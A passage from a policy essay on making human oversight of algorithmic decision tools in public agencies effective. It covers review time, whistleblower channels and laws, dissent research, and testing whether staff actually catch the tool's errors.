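Legal authority to override an AI tool is of little use to staff who don't have time to exercise it. Green has said that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*. An organisation can protect some time for review and still keep most of the expected saving. The office that expected to cut each decision from 30 minutes to ten, saving 333 hours per 1,000 decisions, could allow the full 30 minutes for one case in ten. The average would then rise to 12 minutes and the saving would fall to 300 hours. Caseload targets would also have to allow an average of 12 minutes a case, or staff would lose the extra time.

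Staff also need to remain able to do the work without the tool. An agency could have everyone decide some cases unaided each month. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well despite long use of automation, but that the pilots had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. A caseworker's job consists almost entirely of mental tasks, so regular practice seems sensible. Nobody appears to have tested how much practice caseworkers would need.

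### A report the sponsor cannot stop

A worker who thinks the tool itself is faulty needs a way to report it without going through the manager who bought it. The report could go to the head of internal audit, with a copy to the agency's board. The rulebook should let the auditor demand data from the supplier, a power caseworkers rarely have.

A deadline makes it harder to ignore a report. The agency might confirm receipt within seven days and reply in writing within 30, stating what it checked, what it found and what it will do. If it misses the deadline, the report would go on the agenda of the next board meeting. Staff are more likely to use the channel if they can see that earlier reports received proper answers.

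The US State Department created a comparable Dissent Channel in 1971. Diplomats could send objections to the policy planning staff, who normally had to give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. Requiring a written reply can force managers to consider an objection, but not to accept it. Detert and Edmondson also found that a formal channel does not always make people feel safe.

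The European Commission's AI Office runs an external channel with similar deadlines. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that whistleblowers should receive confirmation within seven working days and learn within 14 whether the office can handle the case. They should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The office mainly supervises general-purpose models, so a complaint about a welfare-scoring tool will usually need to go to a national regulator.

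### Which laws protect whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws generally protect reports of wrongdoing, which is narrower than reports of a tool that works badly.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Main gap for faulty tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers in both the public and private sectors | Breaches of specified EU laws | A tool can be inaccurate without breaking any of those laws |
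| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal employees | Illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or serious danger to the public | Ordinary errors may not count as "gross" |
| US contractor law (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Staff of federal contractors and grant recipients | Similar wrongdoing linked to the contract or grant | Same as above |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and many agency workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Many self-employed contractors are not covered |
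| Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Federal officials and staff of contracted service providers | Illegality, maladministration, waste or danger | Disagreement with government policy does not count |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* gives the clause that extends the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this protection began in August 2026, though some countries may be slow to implement it. The Act's high-risk duties, however, have been delayed until December 2027, or August 2030 for many existing public systems. Until then, an agency that gives its overseers no real authority may not be breaching the Act, so a worker who reports it might have to rely on another law. The directive also covers data protection breaches, which will help in some cases.

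An Australian aged-care assessor who works for a contractor could probably claim protection for reporting that the algorithm had miscalculated someone's funding. But if she objected only to the lack of an override, the government could argue that she was disagreeing with its policy.

Legal protection can also take years. Oguntade lost his post at Veterans Affairs in July 2021, and a court did not rule until September 2026 that the board should hear his case.

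Several proposals would add protection. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would cover employees and contractors who report AI dangers or violations, but its sponsors wrote it mainly with AI companies in mind. Independent politicians in Australia, including David Pocock, have proposed a dedicated whistleblower authority, and British backbenchers have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower. An agency can act before any of these become law by promising in its own rules to protect anyone who reports a suspected fault in good faith, even if the fault is not illegal.

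### Real and assigned disagreement

Decision-makers still have to take a report seriously once it reaches them. Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred choice. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested whether this reduces escalation. Participants first stated privately how they would divide money between two options. The researchers then formed three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate.

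Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. In an earlier experiment with 201 employees and managers, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. An agency that appoints a devil's advocate to a committee of the tool's supporters should therefore expect little benefit.

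An agency could apply this by putting a caseworker who doubts the tool on the renewal committee and asking another member to argue for ending the contract. The analogy is imperfect because Greitemeyer and colleagues studied small groups dividing money, whereas a caseworker may face managers who control her career. She would be safer if the staff chose her for the committee and her own manager did not sit on it.

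### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green's more basic objection to all these remedies is that human oversight can create a false sense of security. Legislators who believe staff will catch the errors may approve a tool they would otherwise reject. When it fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the caseworker who had the final say, even if she had no realistic chance of noticing the error. The belief that staff will catch errors remains common. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in current American policy, from the White House's AI framework to state bills.

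Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the decision and that experiments support the planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. After launch, the agency would keep tracking overrides. He says two common checks on careless overrides, written reasons and supervisor approval, still need evaluation.

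His proposal is more demanding than Canada's impact assessment, a mandatory questionnaire that asks agencies, among other things, whether a system includes human oversight. The answers produce a score from level I to level IV, which determines the safeguards the agency must adopt. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's visa system, cites research warning that such disclosures can give an appearance of accountability while leaving people unable to understand or contest decisions. The answer about human oversight also doesn't show how many errors the humans catch.

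An experiment before launch could also show which version of the screen works best. In an invented example, staff decide 1,000 closed cases in which the tool makes 100 errors.

| Screen | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason for overrides only | 25 | 8 | 83 |
| Equal treatment of both choices | 45 | 30 | 85 |
| Equal treatment, plus a note on what the tool leaves out | 45 | 12 | 67 |

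In this example, equal treatment more than doubles the number of overrides but leaves slightly more mistakes. The note improves the results by helping staff see where their own knowledge is useful. The Colorado trial offers some support for this, since the teams knew that the score ignored the new allegation, but it did not test the effect of that knowledge separately.

Staff can also use known weak spots to decide where to spend their limited time. In the earlier example, where claims with irregular earnings made up 5% of the total but had a 60% error rate, thoroughly checking 50 such claims would cover about 30 errors, compared with about four for 50 claims chosen at random.

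If buying a tool makes managers less tolerant of overrides, a test during the pilot will make oversight look better than it will be under a five-year contract. The agency should therefore repeat the test with planted cases after signing the contract, and again once the first targets and staffing cuts have taken effect. If staff with enough time and information still leave more mistakes than the tool would make alone, the agency should stop presenting their review as a safeguard and decide whether the tool is accurate enough to use without it.
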